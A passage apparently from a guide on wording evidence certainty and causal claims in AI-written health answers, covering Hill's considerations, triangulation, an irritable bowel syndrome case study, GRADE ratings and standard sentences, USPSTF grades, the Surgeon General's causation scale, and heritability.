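Five reasons cover most cases, and each calls for a different sentence. The sample sentences here are invented.

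When few researchers have studied the claim, the reader needs to know how easily the answer could change. A model could write, "Only two small trials have tested whether skipping breakfast brings on migraines, so a larger one could overturn the result."

Sometimes many studies share the same bias, and another one like them won't help. Hill describes a study that asked patients having surgery for a stomach ulcer and patients having a hernia repaired about recent crises at home. A man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation but not surgery for a perforated ulcer. The ulcer patients will therefore report more crises even if crises have nothing to do with ulcers, however often researchers repeat the study. When studies share a flaw like this, a model's answer should name it, for example "People who skip breakfast have more attacks, but none of the studies recorded how they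 had slept."

When results conflict, the model should describe how the studies differ: "Trials in teenagers found an effect and trials in adults did not, but nobody knows whether age is the reason."

Experts may also accept different kinds of evidence. A model could write, "Researchers agree that the cohort studies show a link. Some think that is enough to call it a cause, and others want a trial." It should first check that the experts disagree about the evidence, because two experts can agree on how strong the evidence is and still give opposite advice. Hill, for example, thought slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because little harm would follow if the suspicion was wrong, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food.

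One diagnosis may cover several diseases: "'Headache' covers several conditions, and skipping breakfast may matter in only one of them." An average over all patients can then hide a large effect in a few.

### Weighing evidence without a trial

Without a trial, researchers have to judge from other evidence whether an association is causal. Hill proposed nine things to consider. The last column of this table draws mainly on objections from Shimonovich and colleagues and from Höfler.

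| Consideration | Question | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Confounding can produce a large association, and a real cause can have a small effect. |
| Consistency | Do different studies find it? | They may share a bias. |
| Specificity | Is the factor linked only to this disease? | Most factors affect several diseases, and most diseases have several causes. |
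| Temporality | Did the factor come first? | A slow disease can begin years before its diagnosis. |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | A confounder that rises with the exposure gives the same pattern. |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | The answer depends on what biologists know at the time. |
| Coherence | Does it fit what is known about the disease? | This is hard to separate from plausibility. |
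| Experiment | Does removing the factor reduce the disease? | Something else may have changed at the same time. |
| Analogy | Does a similar factor have a similar effect? | Similar factors can act differently. |

Hill wrote that none of the nine was essential or could settle the matter. They were meant to help people judge whether any other explanation was at least as likely. He warned especially about plausibility. A nineteenth-century essayist had ridiculed the idea that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin on other passengers, but body lice do spread the disease.

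Höfler argues that Hill's list of nine criteria is least useful when many causes interact and nobody is sure how, which is true of most questions people find hard. He also considers temporality a strict requirement, since an effect can't precede its cause. Recent papers, such as *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* (2026), sometimes attribute this requirement to Hill, but he didn't treat any of the nine as required. A model that writes "this link meets seven of Hill's nine criteria" misrepresents him and is falsely precise, because the criteria don't carry equal weight and several overlap.

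The considerations work better as prompts to look for a rival explanation. Höfler uses specificity this way in an example about bicycle helmets. If helmets prevent head injuries, wearers should have fewer head injuries but about as many broken legs as other riders. If they also have fewer broken legs, they are probably just more careful.

Researchers have also developed study designs that remove particular kinds of confounding. In a *natural experiment*, an outside event or an accident of history exposes some people but not others to a possible cause. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow compared houses supplied by two water companies. He found 71 deaths per 10,000 houses where the water was polluted with sewage and 5 where it was not. Such a comparison fails if the two groups differ in some other way that affects the outcome.

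In a *sibling comparison*, researchers compare brothers and sisters who differ in an exposure, which removes the influence of their shared family background. But Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, warn that other differences between the siblings, and errors in recording who was exposed, distort these results more than they would distort a study of unrelated people.

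A *genetic instrument* is an inherited variant that raises or lowers an exposure, such as blood pressure. People get their variants at conception, so the variants are largely unrelated to income and to habits such as diet. If people with variants that raise blood pressure have more heart disease, blood pressure is probably a cause, unless the variants also affect the heart by another route. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, usually tests lifelong exposure, so its results may not apply to a change in blood pressure that begins at age 50.

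Since every method has a weakness, Lawlor and colleagues recommend *triangulation*, which means comparing approaches whose main biases are unrelated and, ideally, push in opposite directions. In their example, genetic studies, cohort studies and drug trials all found that lower blood pressure reduced the risk of coronary heart disease. The effect was largest in the genetic studies and smallest in the trials. Known biases would probably have exaggerated the cohort and trial results, so they could not explain that order. A possible explanation is the length of exposure, which averaged about 55 years in the genetic studies, 13 in the cohorts and under 5 in the trials.

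Running several statistical methods on the same data is not triangulation, because an unmeasured confounder would bias all the results. Triangulation also relies on researchers correctly judging the direction of each bias, so it supports a conclusion such as "lower blood pressure protects the heart" better than it supports an exact figure.

### What causes irritable bowel syndrome?

Irritable bowel syndrome (IBS) is recurrent abdominal pain with changes in bowel habits, and it affects roughly one person in 20. Specialists have not settled its cause. *An evidence-based update on the diagnosis and management of irritable bowel syndrome* (Black and Ford, 2025) calls the cause incompletely understood and says that most patients have no single explanation. Jan Tack, president of the Rome Foundation, which publishes the diagnostic criteria, has worked on three editions of them. In *What Is New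 in the Rome V Criteria*, Tack (2026) says the list of research still needed has stayed mostly the same each time.

Specialists do agree on one trigger, gastroenteritis, which is an infection of the stomach and bowel.

**Does infection make IBS more frequent?** It almost certainly does. *Prevalence of irritable bowel syndrome and functional dyspepsia after acute gastroenteritis* (Porcari, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2023) combined 47 observational studies and found that the odds of IBS were more than four times as high after gastroenteritis as without it. An outbreak of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in Isfahan, Iran, came close to a natural experiment. *Risk Factors of Developing Postinfectious Irritable Bowel Syndrome in Shigellosis Patients* reports that 31.8% of patients hospitalised with the infection developed IBS over five years, compared with 5.7% of patients of the same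 age and sex admitted for other reasons.

The Isfahan researchers looked back years after the outbreak, so some patients may already have had undiagnosed IBS. BMJ Group's *Aggressive and pro-inflammatory bacteria and COVID-19 virus possible culprits* (2024) notes that several of the studies Porcari and colleagues combined had no laboratory test confirming the infection. But a confounder would have to be very strong to explain differences this large.

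**How much does infection raise the risk of IBS, and in whom?** Porcari and colleagues found that 14.5% of people developed IBS after gastroenteritis. Some of them would have developed it anyway, so this figure does not measure the effect of the infection. It also varies by germ, and was 20.7% for *Campylobacter*. For COVID-19, *Post-COVID-19 and Irritable Bowel Syndrome* cites one review that found IBS in 12% of patients and another that found it in 0.17%. The reviews' studies differed so much in their patients and length of follow-up that averaging the two results would be meaningless.

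A model summarising the Isfahan study could easily misread its adjusted odds ratio of about 17 as "17 times as likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and when an outcome is common, an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of risks. The raw percentages in the study differ by a factor of 5.6.

**What is the mechanism?** Nobody knows. Black and Ford list several possible mechanisms: a leakier bowel lining, changes in gut bacteria, abnormal bowel movement, oversensitive nerves and altered pain processing in the brain. Tack reports that FODMAPs, a group of carbohydrates that ferment in the bowel, caused the same gas and swelling in patients and healthy volunteers, but only the patients had symptoms. This suggests that patients' nerves or brains respond differently to the same gas and swelling, at least after meals, but it doesn't show how an infection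 would cause this difference.

The share of IBS cases that infection causes is also unknown, as Brett (2024) points out in a comment on the review. The 14.5% is the share of infected people who get IBS, and a model can easily misreport it as the share of IBS cases that infection causes. *Comparison of sociodemographic factors, lifestyle, and gastrointestinal symptoms* reports that 7.5% of 199 IBS patients said an infection or antibiotics had set off their symptoms. That figure depends on patients' memory and includes cases they attributed to antibiotics.

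**Did it cause this person's IBS?** If infection explains the whole difference in Isfahan, about four in five of the infected patients who developed IBS would not have developed it without the infection. "Probably" is therefore a reasonable answer for someone whose symptoms began with confirmed dysentery and never cleared. If the person remembers no infection, nobody can tell whether one caused their IBS.

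The diagnosis may also be wrong. Black and Ford report that up to one in three patients with suspected diarrhoea-type IBS are found on testing to have bile acid diarrhoea, which has its own treatment. The definition of IBS has also changed. The Rome V criteria, published in 2026, include more people with milder symptoms than the previous edition did, according to AGA's *Rome V criteria capture more people with IBS, but a milder group*. Risks measured under older definitions may therefore not apply to people diagnosed under the new one.

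For other suspected causes, even the first claim is open. IBS is more common in people with psychological conditions, but either could lead to the other, or something else could cause both. *The Association Between Irritable Bowel Syndrome and Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2026), a genetic-instrument study of gut bacteria, tested 207 groups of microbes and 205 of their biochemical pathways and reported 25 causal relationships. Unless the cut-off is stricter than the usual p < 0.05, chance alone would produce about 21 positive results in that many tests. The paper also calls gut bacteria a confirmed risk factor, but Black and Ford write only that changes in them may be involved, so a model that repeated the paper's wording would overstate the evidence.

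The certainty labels in this table are informal judgements, not GRADE ratings.

| Claim | Certainty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gut infection makes IBS more frequent. | Strong | Many studies find a large association, and the infection comes first. |
| About one in seven people develop IBS after a gut infection. | Fair as a rough average, weak for some germs | Results conflict, and studies differ in germ, patients and follow-up. |
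| Infection leads to IBS through a known mechanism. | Weak | The evidence is indirect, and IBS may be several diseases. |
| Infection accounts for a known share of IBS cases. | Very weak | There are few studies, and patients may misremember. |
| Infection caused this person's IBS. | Fair after a confirmed infection, otherwise unknown | Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. |
| Stress or psychological illness makes IBS more frequent. | Weak to fair | The direction of cause is unclear. |
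| Changes in gut bacteria make IBS more frequent. | Weak | Some positive results may be due to chance, and experts differ on what they prove. |

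## How clinical reference works word uncertainty

The labels in the table on irritable bowel syndrome, such as "strong" and "weak", have no agreed definitions, so another writer might use them differently. Medical organisations have tried to avoid this problem by agreeing on scales for rating evidence, and some have also agreed on sentences for each rating. A developer could train a model to use these scales and sentences. But most of them were made for questions about treatment and fit questions about causes less well.

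### How reviewers rate evidence with GRADE

GRADE is short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers. In 2025, GRADE co-creator Gordon Guyatt and his colleagues published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven papers.

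Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome separately. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of compression stockings on flights of more than six hours. There is high-certainty evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots deep in the leg, with about 1 case per 1,000 low-risk travellers instead of 10. Certainty is moderate for clots in veins near the skin and low for swelling, even though stockings lowered the average swelling score by 4.7 points on a ten-point scale. A model that wrote "the evidence for compression stockings is strong" would be right about deep clots but would overstate the evidence on swelling.

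Some publications also give one overall rating. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* explains that this is usually the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. A treatment with a "low" overall rating may therefore have good evidence for the outcome a user asked about.

The initial rating depends on the type of study. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from cohort studies and other non-randomised studies starts at low because of possible confounding. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I, a newer checklist, start all studies at high but normally take two levels off non-randomised ones, which brings them down to low as well.

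Reviewers then look for five problems. A serious problem normally lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but no rating can fall below very low.

| Problem | What reviewers ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies have distorted the result? | The people who measured swelling knew who had worn stockings. |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree for no known reason? | Trials of probiotics found very different effects on how long children's diarrhoea lasted. |
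| Indirectness | Did the studies examine different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question? | Nobody had checked that the swelling scale measured swelling well. |
| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible results too wide? | Stockings might prevent most clots near the skin, or slightly increase them. |
| Publication bias | Are unfavourable results missing? | Drug companies left many unfavourable antidepressant trials unpublished. |

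*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the antidepressant example. The US Food and Drug Administration had records of 74 trials and judged 38 of them positive, of which journals published 37. Of the 36 trials the agency did not judge positive, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. Someone who read only the journals would have found 48 apparently positive trials and three others.

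Flawed studies don't always lower the rating of the evidence. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the three sound trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day on average, while six weaker ones found 4.4 days. The reviewers used only the sound trials, which included most of the patients, and didn't lower the rating. If the two groups of trials had agreed, Guyatt and colleagues would have kept them all without lowering the rating, because agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect on the results. So flaws in some of the trials aren't enough reason for a model to call the evidence weak.

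Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence from non-randomised studies if they have found no serious problem with it. One reason to do so is a large effect, because confounding is unlikely to produce one. Reviewers consider raising the rating by one level if a factor at least doubles or halves a risk, and by two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

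A second reason is a dose-response gradient, the "gradient" on Hill's list, though it can mislead. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The third reason applies when any remaining confounding would have worked against the result. Suppose a drug goes mainly to the sickest patients, and they still do better than the others. The difference in their health can't explain the benefit, and has probably hidden part of it. Schünemann and colleagues list all three reasons, but Core GRADE keeps only the first two, so two careful teams using different versions can rate the same evidence differently.

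GRADE ratings can also differ because they rely on judgement. Guyatt and colleagues describe one review that counted a study as high risk if it had a single serious flaw, another that required two, and a third that required three. They consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and anything higher questionable. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* advises reviewers to conclude that the apparent rating is wrong if their informed impression is lower. A GRADE rating is best understood as a structured expert opinion, with reasons that readers can check.

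### Strong evidence and strong recommendations

GRADE also classifies recommendations as strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means the benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens, or the reverse. Guideline panels also consider what patients value and, when they advise a whole health system, the cost. Panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) allows exceptions only in special circumstances.

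This rule does not hold in reverse, because a panel can make a conditional recommendation when the evidence is strong. Imagine a migraine drug that prevents one attack a year and causes mild nausea every day. Even if large trials established both effects with high certainty, a panel would make only a conditional recommendation, because many patients would rather have the extra attack. A model that saw "conditional recommendation" and told a user that the evidence for the drug was weak would be wrong.

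Slight evidence can justify a health agency's advice to avoid something, as Hill argued about the morning sickness drug. A model can easily mistake such advice for proof of harm. "The agency advises against it" and "it causes the disease" are separate claims, and a model needs a source for each.

### Sentences that combine size and certainty

In a review of ways to improve access to cataract surgery, nearly twice as many people had the operation when providers waived the fee, but the certainty of the evidence was low. Readers told only that waiving fees increases uptake will think the matter is settled, while "limited evidence" alone doesn't tell them what the studies found. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) provides standard sentences that give both the result and its certainty. This table gives one version of each for a treatment that reduces something.

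| Size of effect | High certainty | Moderate certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | results in a large reduction | probably results in a large reduction | may result in a large reduction |
| Moderate | reduces | probably reduces | may reduce |
| Small but important | reduces slightly | probably reduces slightly | may reduce slightly |
| Trivial or none | results in little to no difference | probably results in little to no difference | may result in little to no difference |

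Reviewers can write "likely" instead of "probably", and "the evidence suggests" instead of "may". When certainty is very low, they write "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect", whatever the size of the effect. If the very low rating was close to low, they can add a direction, as in "may reduce attacks, but the evidence is very uncertain".

The writer chooses a row by looking at the best estimate and at absolute numbers. A treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16% prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000 people if 20 of them would otherwise have had one, and 32 if 200 would have. Most people would call the first effect small and the second moderate or large. The width of the confidence interval, the range of plausible values around the estimate, affects the choice of column instead. In an example from Santesso and colleagues, a treatment improves quality of life by 1.5 points, with an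 interval from 1.2 points worse to 4.2 points better. If the smallest improvement that matters is 1 point and certainty is low, the standard sentence is that the treatment may improve quality of life, though many writers would report "no effect" because the interval includes zero.

The team first developed such sentences in 2010. Users found them too restrictive, so the team discussed a longer list at three workshops in 2016 and 2017 and then ran a survey in 2018. The 110 respondents rated sentences about five review results as unacceptable, acceptable or ideal. The team had decided in advance to revise any sentence that more than 40% found unacceptable. Of the 85 people who answered the question, 84 agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty.

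The comments on the weakest evidence are the most useful for anyone training a model. One draft wording was "may reduce the outcome slightly but we are uncertain", which 37% of respondents rejected in one example and 46% in another. Some said that readers could misunderstand "we are uncertain" and suggested writing that the evidence is uncertain. This distinction between certainty of evidence and model confidence matters even more for a chatbot, because readers can at least assume that a review team has read the studies, but they can't assume that about a model.

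Nobody seems to have found a very good word for low certainty. Half the respondents rejected "appears", and the team deleted it. 57% rejected "suggests", but the team kept it as "the evidence suggests". It also kept "may", although some respondents complained that it could mean "may or may not".

Survey respondents rated only whether the sentences were acceptable, not what they understood by them. Most (72%) were specialists in the methods of reviews or guidelines, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews. The results therefore show that experts can agree on "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low certainty, but they do not show that a patient would notice the difference.

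The standard sentences also leave out the reason for the uncertainty. In an early draft, the wording depended on that reason. Evidence whose only problem was being very imprecise got "we are very uncertain", and evidence that was both imprecise and at risk of bias got "possibly". The team simplified the system by basing the wording only on the overall level of certainty. As a result, "may reduce" can describe two small, careful trials or 20 large, biased studies. A model can add a clause giving the reason.

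Santesso and colleagues warn against applying the template automatically because the result can be monotonous. GRADEpro, the software that many reviewers use, generates the sentences but lets the reviewer edit them. An answer that began every sentence with "X may" would be hard to read, and readers would probably stop noticing the hedge. A model can state the certainty once for a group of claims instead of repeating it for each one.

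Another Cochrane rule would help with the rewriting errors described earlier. In *Reporting the review*, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) tell reviewers to give each effect's direction, size and GRADE rating in the abstract. They also ask reviewers to check that someone who reads only a short version would reach the same overall understanding as someone who reads the full review. A developer could use the same check for a model's summaries.

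### How often the evidence is high certainty

If reviewers apply GRADE as intended, unhedged sentences should be uncommon. In a random sample of Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and March 2021, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) found 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care and had rated with GRADE.

For 158 of the interventions (10.1%), the evidence on the main outcome (the first primary outcome listed in the review) was high certainty. Another 31 had high-certainty evidence on a different outcome. The best rating on any outcome was moderate for 30.1% of all the interventions, low for 34% and very low for 23.8%. So for more than half of the interventions, the standard sentence would contain "may" or "very uncertain" even for the best-supported outcome.

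The study's best-known figure is lower, at 5.6%. It covers the 87 interventions that had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome, a statistically significant benefit, and a favourable verdict from the reviewers. Treatments outside this group may still work. Those with moderate-certainty evidence probably do, and many others may work but lack good trials. The sample also left out comparisons between two active treatments, so it does not represent everything doctors do. A model could easily summarise the paper, *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence*, as "most treatments don't work" or "only 5.6% of treatments work", but the study supports neither claim.

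The evidence on harms was thinner. Reviewers had measured harms for only 577 of the interventions, and 33 of those had high-certainty evidence. If a model writes that a treatment "has no known side effects", the claim may be true only because nobody has looked carefully.

### The Task Force's letter grades

The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel of experts, advises on screening, counselling and preventive drugs for people without symptoms, and gives each service a letter grade. In USPSTF's *Grade Definitions*, an A means high certainty that the net benefit (benefits minus harms) is substantial. A B means high certainty that the net benefit is moderate, or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial. A C means at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small, and a D means moderate or high certainty that there is none or that the harms outweigh the benefits.

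The fifth grade is an I, for insufficient evidence. The Task Force uses it when studies are missing, poor or in conflict, so that it can't compare the benefits with the harms. A D, by contrast, means the panel has enough evidence to advise against the service. Models often need to make this distinction. "There is no evidence that it works" could describe either grade, so a model should instead write "Studies show that it doesn't help" or "Nobody has tested it well enough to know," whichever is true.

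The letters are less useful as a record of certainty, because each one combines certainty with the size of the benefit. A reader who sees a B can't tell whether the panel was highly or only moderately certain. A C can mean that the evidence is excellent but the benefit is small, though it looks like a mediocre rating of the evidence.

The Task Force also defines certainty in an unusual way, as the likelihood that its assessment of the net benefit is correct. This resembles a model's confidence in its answer. For a panel that has just reviewed all the studies, such confidence is nearly equivalent to the strength of the evidence. The two can differ greatly for a model that has retained only part of a study, so the definition doesn't work for models.

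USPSTF grades also need dates because their definitions have changed. In 1998, a C meant the panel made no recommendation for or against routine use. From 2007 it meant a recommendation against routine use, and since 2012 it has meant offering the service to selected patients. A model trained on pages from all three periods could easily give the wrong meaning. New evidence can change a grade, but USPSTF notes in its manual that new methods or definitions can too.

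A grade that is still on the Task Force's website may not reflect recent studies, which is now another reason to check its date. The Task Force normally meets three times a year, but it had not met for a year when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed eight new members in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026).

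### The Surgeon General's scale for causes

GRADE and the Task Force both start from something a doctor or patient could do. The US Surgeon General, the federal government's leading spokesperson on public health, instead needed a scale for judging whether smoking causes particular diseases. Beginning with the 2004 report on smoking, the Surgeon General put each conclusion into one of four categories. The National Center for Chronic Disease Prevention and Health Promotion published a plain-language version of each category.

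| Category in the report | Plain version |
|---|---|
| Sufficient to infer a causal relationship | Proven to cause the disease |
| Suggestive but not sufficient to infer a causal relationship | May cause the disease |
| Inadequate to infer the presence or absence of a causal relationship | Not enough proof that smoking does or does not cause the disease |
| Suggestive of no causal relationship | Probably does not cause the disease |

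This scale is closer to what people ask a chatbot because it is about causation. A writer using it can't avoid the question of cause by writing "is linked to". It also separates "we can't tell" from "probably not", much as the Task Force separates an I statement from a D grade.

The plain versions are less consistent than the originals. "Suggestive" evidence becomes "may" when it points towards a cause and "probably" when it points away from one. A reader who compared the two would think the evidence against a link was stronger, though the reports use the same word for both. The scale also has no category for a link that researchers have firmly ruled out.

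The main omission in wording such as "proven to cause the disease" is the size of the effect. The phrase fits both a factor that multiplies a risk by 20 and one that raises it by a quarter. The International Agency for Research on Cancer's hazard groups have the same limitation. A model that borrows such wording has to add the absolute risk, or readers may assume that a proven cause is a major one.

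The Surgeon General's scale and GRADE can lead to very different ratings of the same evidence. In 2006, the Surgeon General judged the evidence sufficient to conclude that second-hand smoke causes coronary heart disease, which in plain language would be "proven". Under GRADE, the cohort and case-control studies would start at low certainty, and the effect, an increase in risk of roughly 25% to 30%, is too small to raise the rating. A clear dose-response gradient might raise it to moderate. The standard GRADE wording would be that second-hand smoke "may increase" heart disease if the rating stayed low, or "probably increases" it if the rating rose to moderate.

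Much of the gap arises because the ratings describe different things. Schünemann and colleagues define certainty as confidence that an estimate is close to the true value. The Surgeon General's panels ask whether the relationship is causal, and they weigh considerations much like Hill's. Someone can be sure that second-hand smoke harms the heart but unsure whether it raises the risk by 15% or 40%. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ask reviewers to first choose what they are rating, which could be whether an effect exists or whether it is a particular size. A model should check which of these the reviewers rated before it turns "low certainty" into "scientists doubt that X causes Y".

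### Causes of schizophrenia in ordinary prose

Most people who look up the causes of a disease don't read GRADE tables. They read an encyclopedia, a textbook or a patient website such as the NHS's, where the explanation is in ordinary prose. Models have read a great deal of this prose, and their answers often resemble it. The following passage on schizophrenia is invented, but its phrases are common in such works:

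"The exact cause of schizophrenia is not fully understood. The condition is thought to be multifactorial, with genetic and environmental factors both playing a role. It is more common in people who have a parent or sibling with schizophrenia, although most patients have no such relative. Cannabis use has been linked to the condition. Growing up in a city is associated with a higher risk in northern Europe, but less consistently elsewhere. Dopamine is believed to be involved, because most of the drugs that relieve symptoms block its action."

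Nothing in the passage is false, and about half of it is useful.

| Phrase | What a reader learns from it | How to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| "not fully understood" | Nothing. It fits almost any disease. | "Nobody knows why one identical twin can develop schizophrenia while the other does not." |
| "thought to be multifactorial" | Very little, and "thought to be" adds doubt where there is hardly any. | "In most cases, no single gene or event is enough to cause it." |
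| "genetic and environmental factors both playing a role" | Nothing, because it names no factor. | "About a quarter of people born without a certain piece of chromosome 22 develop schizophrenia or a similar illness, but few patients have this deletion." |
| "although most patients have no such relative" | Family history is not required. | Add the risks: about 10 in 100 with an affected parent, and about 1 in 100 overall. |
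| "has been linked to" | There is an association, but not whether it is causal. | "Heavy cannabis users develop schizophrenia more often. Cannabis may cause some of these cases, but early symptoms may also lead people to use it." |
| "in northern Europe, but less consistently elsewhere" | Where the finding holds. | Keep it. |
| "believed to be involved, because" | What the belief is based on. | Add that a drug can relieve symptoms without acting on whatever started the illness. |

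Besides asking whether a hedge would fit another disease equally well, this passage suggests a second test for an empty hedge, which is whether new evidence could make it false. If none could, the reader learns nothing from it about the state of the research. "Has been linked to" and "not fully understood" would both still be true if researchers proved that cannabis caused a tenth of all cases. But the phrase about northern Europe would have to change if good studies found the same risk in cities everywhere.

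Prose can convey more than the scales can. The sentence about dopamine gives a claim, its basis and a hint of its weakness in 17 words, and no GRADE category would convey all of that. A good writer can also explain how several causes act together. But hedges in prose have no fixed meaning. One author may use "believed to" for a near certainty and another for a guess, and a model trained on both may use the phrase just as inconsistently.

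### Where GRADE stops working for causes

Guyatt (2025), in *Core GRADE 1*, describes GRADE as a way to summarise evidence comparing alternative care options, but others have extended it. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, Australian advice for guideline writers, applies it to exposures and tests as well as interventions, and GRADE guidance by Murad and colleagues discusses a dose-response gradient between a thyroid-related hormone and thyroid cancer. Santesso and colleagues suggest that the standard sentences could also work for prognosis, as in "age may be associated with hip fractures". GRADE can therefore be used outside treatment, but three problems remain when the question is what causes a disease.

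Few suspected causes can be tested in a trial, so most of the evidence starts at low certainty. The evidence for the chromosome deletion would rise to high, because the deletion raises the risk of schizophrenia more than fivefold. Heavy cannabis use is associated with roughly four times the odds, which could justify raising the evidence one level, but only if reviewers were satisfied that early symptoms and shared genes did not explain the link. Most causes of common diseases have much smaller effects, so the evidence for them would stay at low. A model that followed GRADE strictly would therefore write "may" for causes with small effects whether researchers were sure of them or doubted them, and readers could not tell which were well established.

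In principle, a natural experiment or a genetic instrument could justify a better rating, because it removes some of the confounding that the low starting level is meant to allow for. Reviewers who use ROBINS-I can choose not to lower the rating by the usual two levels if they justify the choice in detail. But Schünemann and colleagues write that there are very few examples so far where this was appropriate.

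GRADE also covers only the first two of the five claims in "What causes it?", which are that a factor makes the disease more frequent and by how much. It has no rating for a mechanism (such as the claim about dopamine), the share of cases a factor accounts for, or the cause of one person's illness. If a model put a GRADE label on an answer that covered all five claims, readers would assume the label applied to all of them.

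The last problem is that "associated with", the wording Santesso and colleagues suggest for prognosis, makes no causal claim. This is correct for prognosis, where a doctor may only want to predict who will get worse. But someone who asks what causes schizophrenia wants to know whether an association is causal, and the answer has to address that, even if only to say that nobody has been able to tell.

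A model also shouldn't invent ratings. "Moderate certainty" should mean that reviewers gave that rating, and a model that attaches it to its own impression is falsely precise. It can still follow the rule behind the standard sentences and write "probably" for well-supported claims and "may" for weaker ones.

| System | What a model can borrow | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE ratings | Judge each claim separately, and give a reason for every doubt. | They were built for interventions. Evidence about causes usually starts at low, and mechanisms, shares of cases and individual cases get no rating. |
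| Standard GRADE sentences | State the size of the effect and the certainty together, and use each hedge for one level only. | They leave out why the evidence is weak, and they need someone to have rated it first. |
| Task Force grades | Separate "it doesn't help" from "nobody knows", and give the date of the verdict. | One letter combines certainty with the size of the benefit, and the grades cover services, not causes. |
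| Surgeon General's scale | Say whether the evidence supports causation, and separate "not enough evidence" from "probably not a cause". | It gives no effect size, and its plain versions use different words for similar evidence. |
| Narrative references | Explain what a belief is based on, where a finding holds and how causes act together. | Their hedges have no fixed meaning, and phrases like "multifactorial" often replace an explanation. |

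## Numbers in multifactor explanations

GRADE has no rating for the share of a disease that a cause accounts for, but people want such figures and models provide them. A model might write that depression is "40% genetic, 60% environmental", or that "a third of cases are due to diet". Both statements can come from sound research. The 40% is a share of the differences between people in one population, while the diet figure is the share of cases that would not have occurred if people had eaten differently. Neither figure describes a share of one person's illness or divides the disease into separate portions for each cause, as readers tend to assume.

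### Heritability

Heritability is the proportion of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from genetic differences between its members. Geneticists measure the variation as variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the simplest model:

heritability = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

Suppose the genetic variance is 4 and the environmental variance is 6. Heritability is then 4/10, or 40%. If living conditions become more equal and the environmental variance falls to 2, heritability rises to 4/6, or 67%, although nobody's genes have changed. This environmental change removes 40% of the total variation, but a reader who sees "67% genetic" will probably conclude that the environment hardly matters.

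Something similar seems to have happened with human lifespan. *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%* (Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues, 2026) compared Swedish twins born in three periods between 1900 and 1935. Over those periods, the death rate from outside causes such as accidents and infections fell by about two-thirds, and the heritability of lifespan roughly doubled. The comparison covers only about 1,000 pairs of twins, but it fits the paper's simulations, in which early deaths from outside causes hide genetic differences in how people age.

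Published estimates of the heritability of lifespan range from 6%, in a study of large family trees, to the 55% that Shenhar and colleagues calculated. Their figure applies to a hypothetical population in which everyone reaches 15 and nobody dies of an external cause. No real population meets those conditions, and the statement "lifespan is 55% genetic" leaves them out.

Heritability can't be used to divide one person's trait into genetic and environmental parts. If the heritability of height is 70%, it doesn't follow that 126 cm of a 180 cm man's height comes from his genes and the other 54 cm from his environment.

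The remainder isn't all "environmental" either. In *Lifespan may be 50% heritable, study suggests*, Joris Deelen, one of Shenhar's co-authors, rightly told Atkinson that the figure doesn't guarantee anyone a long life. But he then said that "the rest is based on what you do and where you live". In the paper, he and his colleagues write that the rest probably also includes biological chance and genetic effects that don't simply add together. Readers who are told that the other half is up to them may blame themselves for bad luck.

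The most harmful misreading of heritability is that a highly heritable disease is hard to prevent. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder in which the body can't break down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. Untreated children develop severe intellectual disability, but a diet low in phenylalanine prevents it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives a second example, from poultry. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The two farmers would calculate very different heritabilities, each correct for its own flock. Every yellow-shanked bird needed both the genes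 and the corn, so there is no sensible way to divide the cause into genetic and dietary shares.

### Twin estimates and DNA estimates

The heritability of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight for height, is about 70% in twin studies and 34% in a recent study of measured DNA. A model that quotes either figure as "the heritability" leaves out the method used to estimate it.

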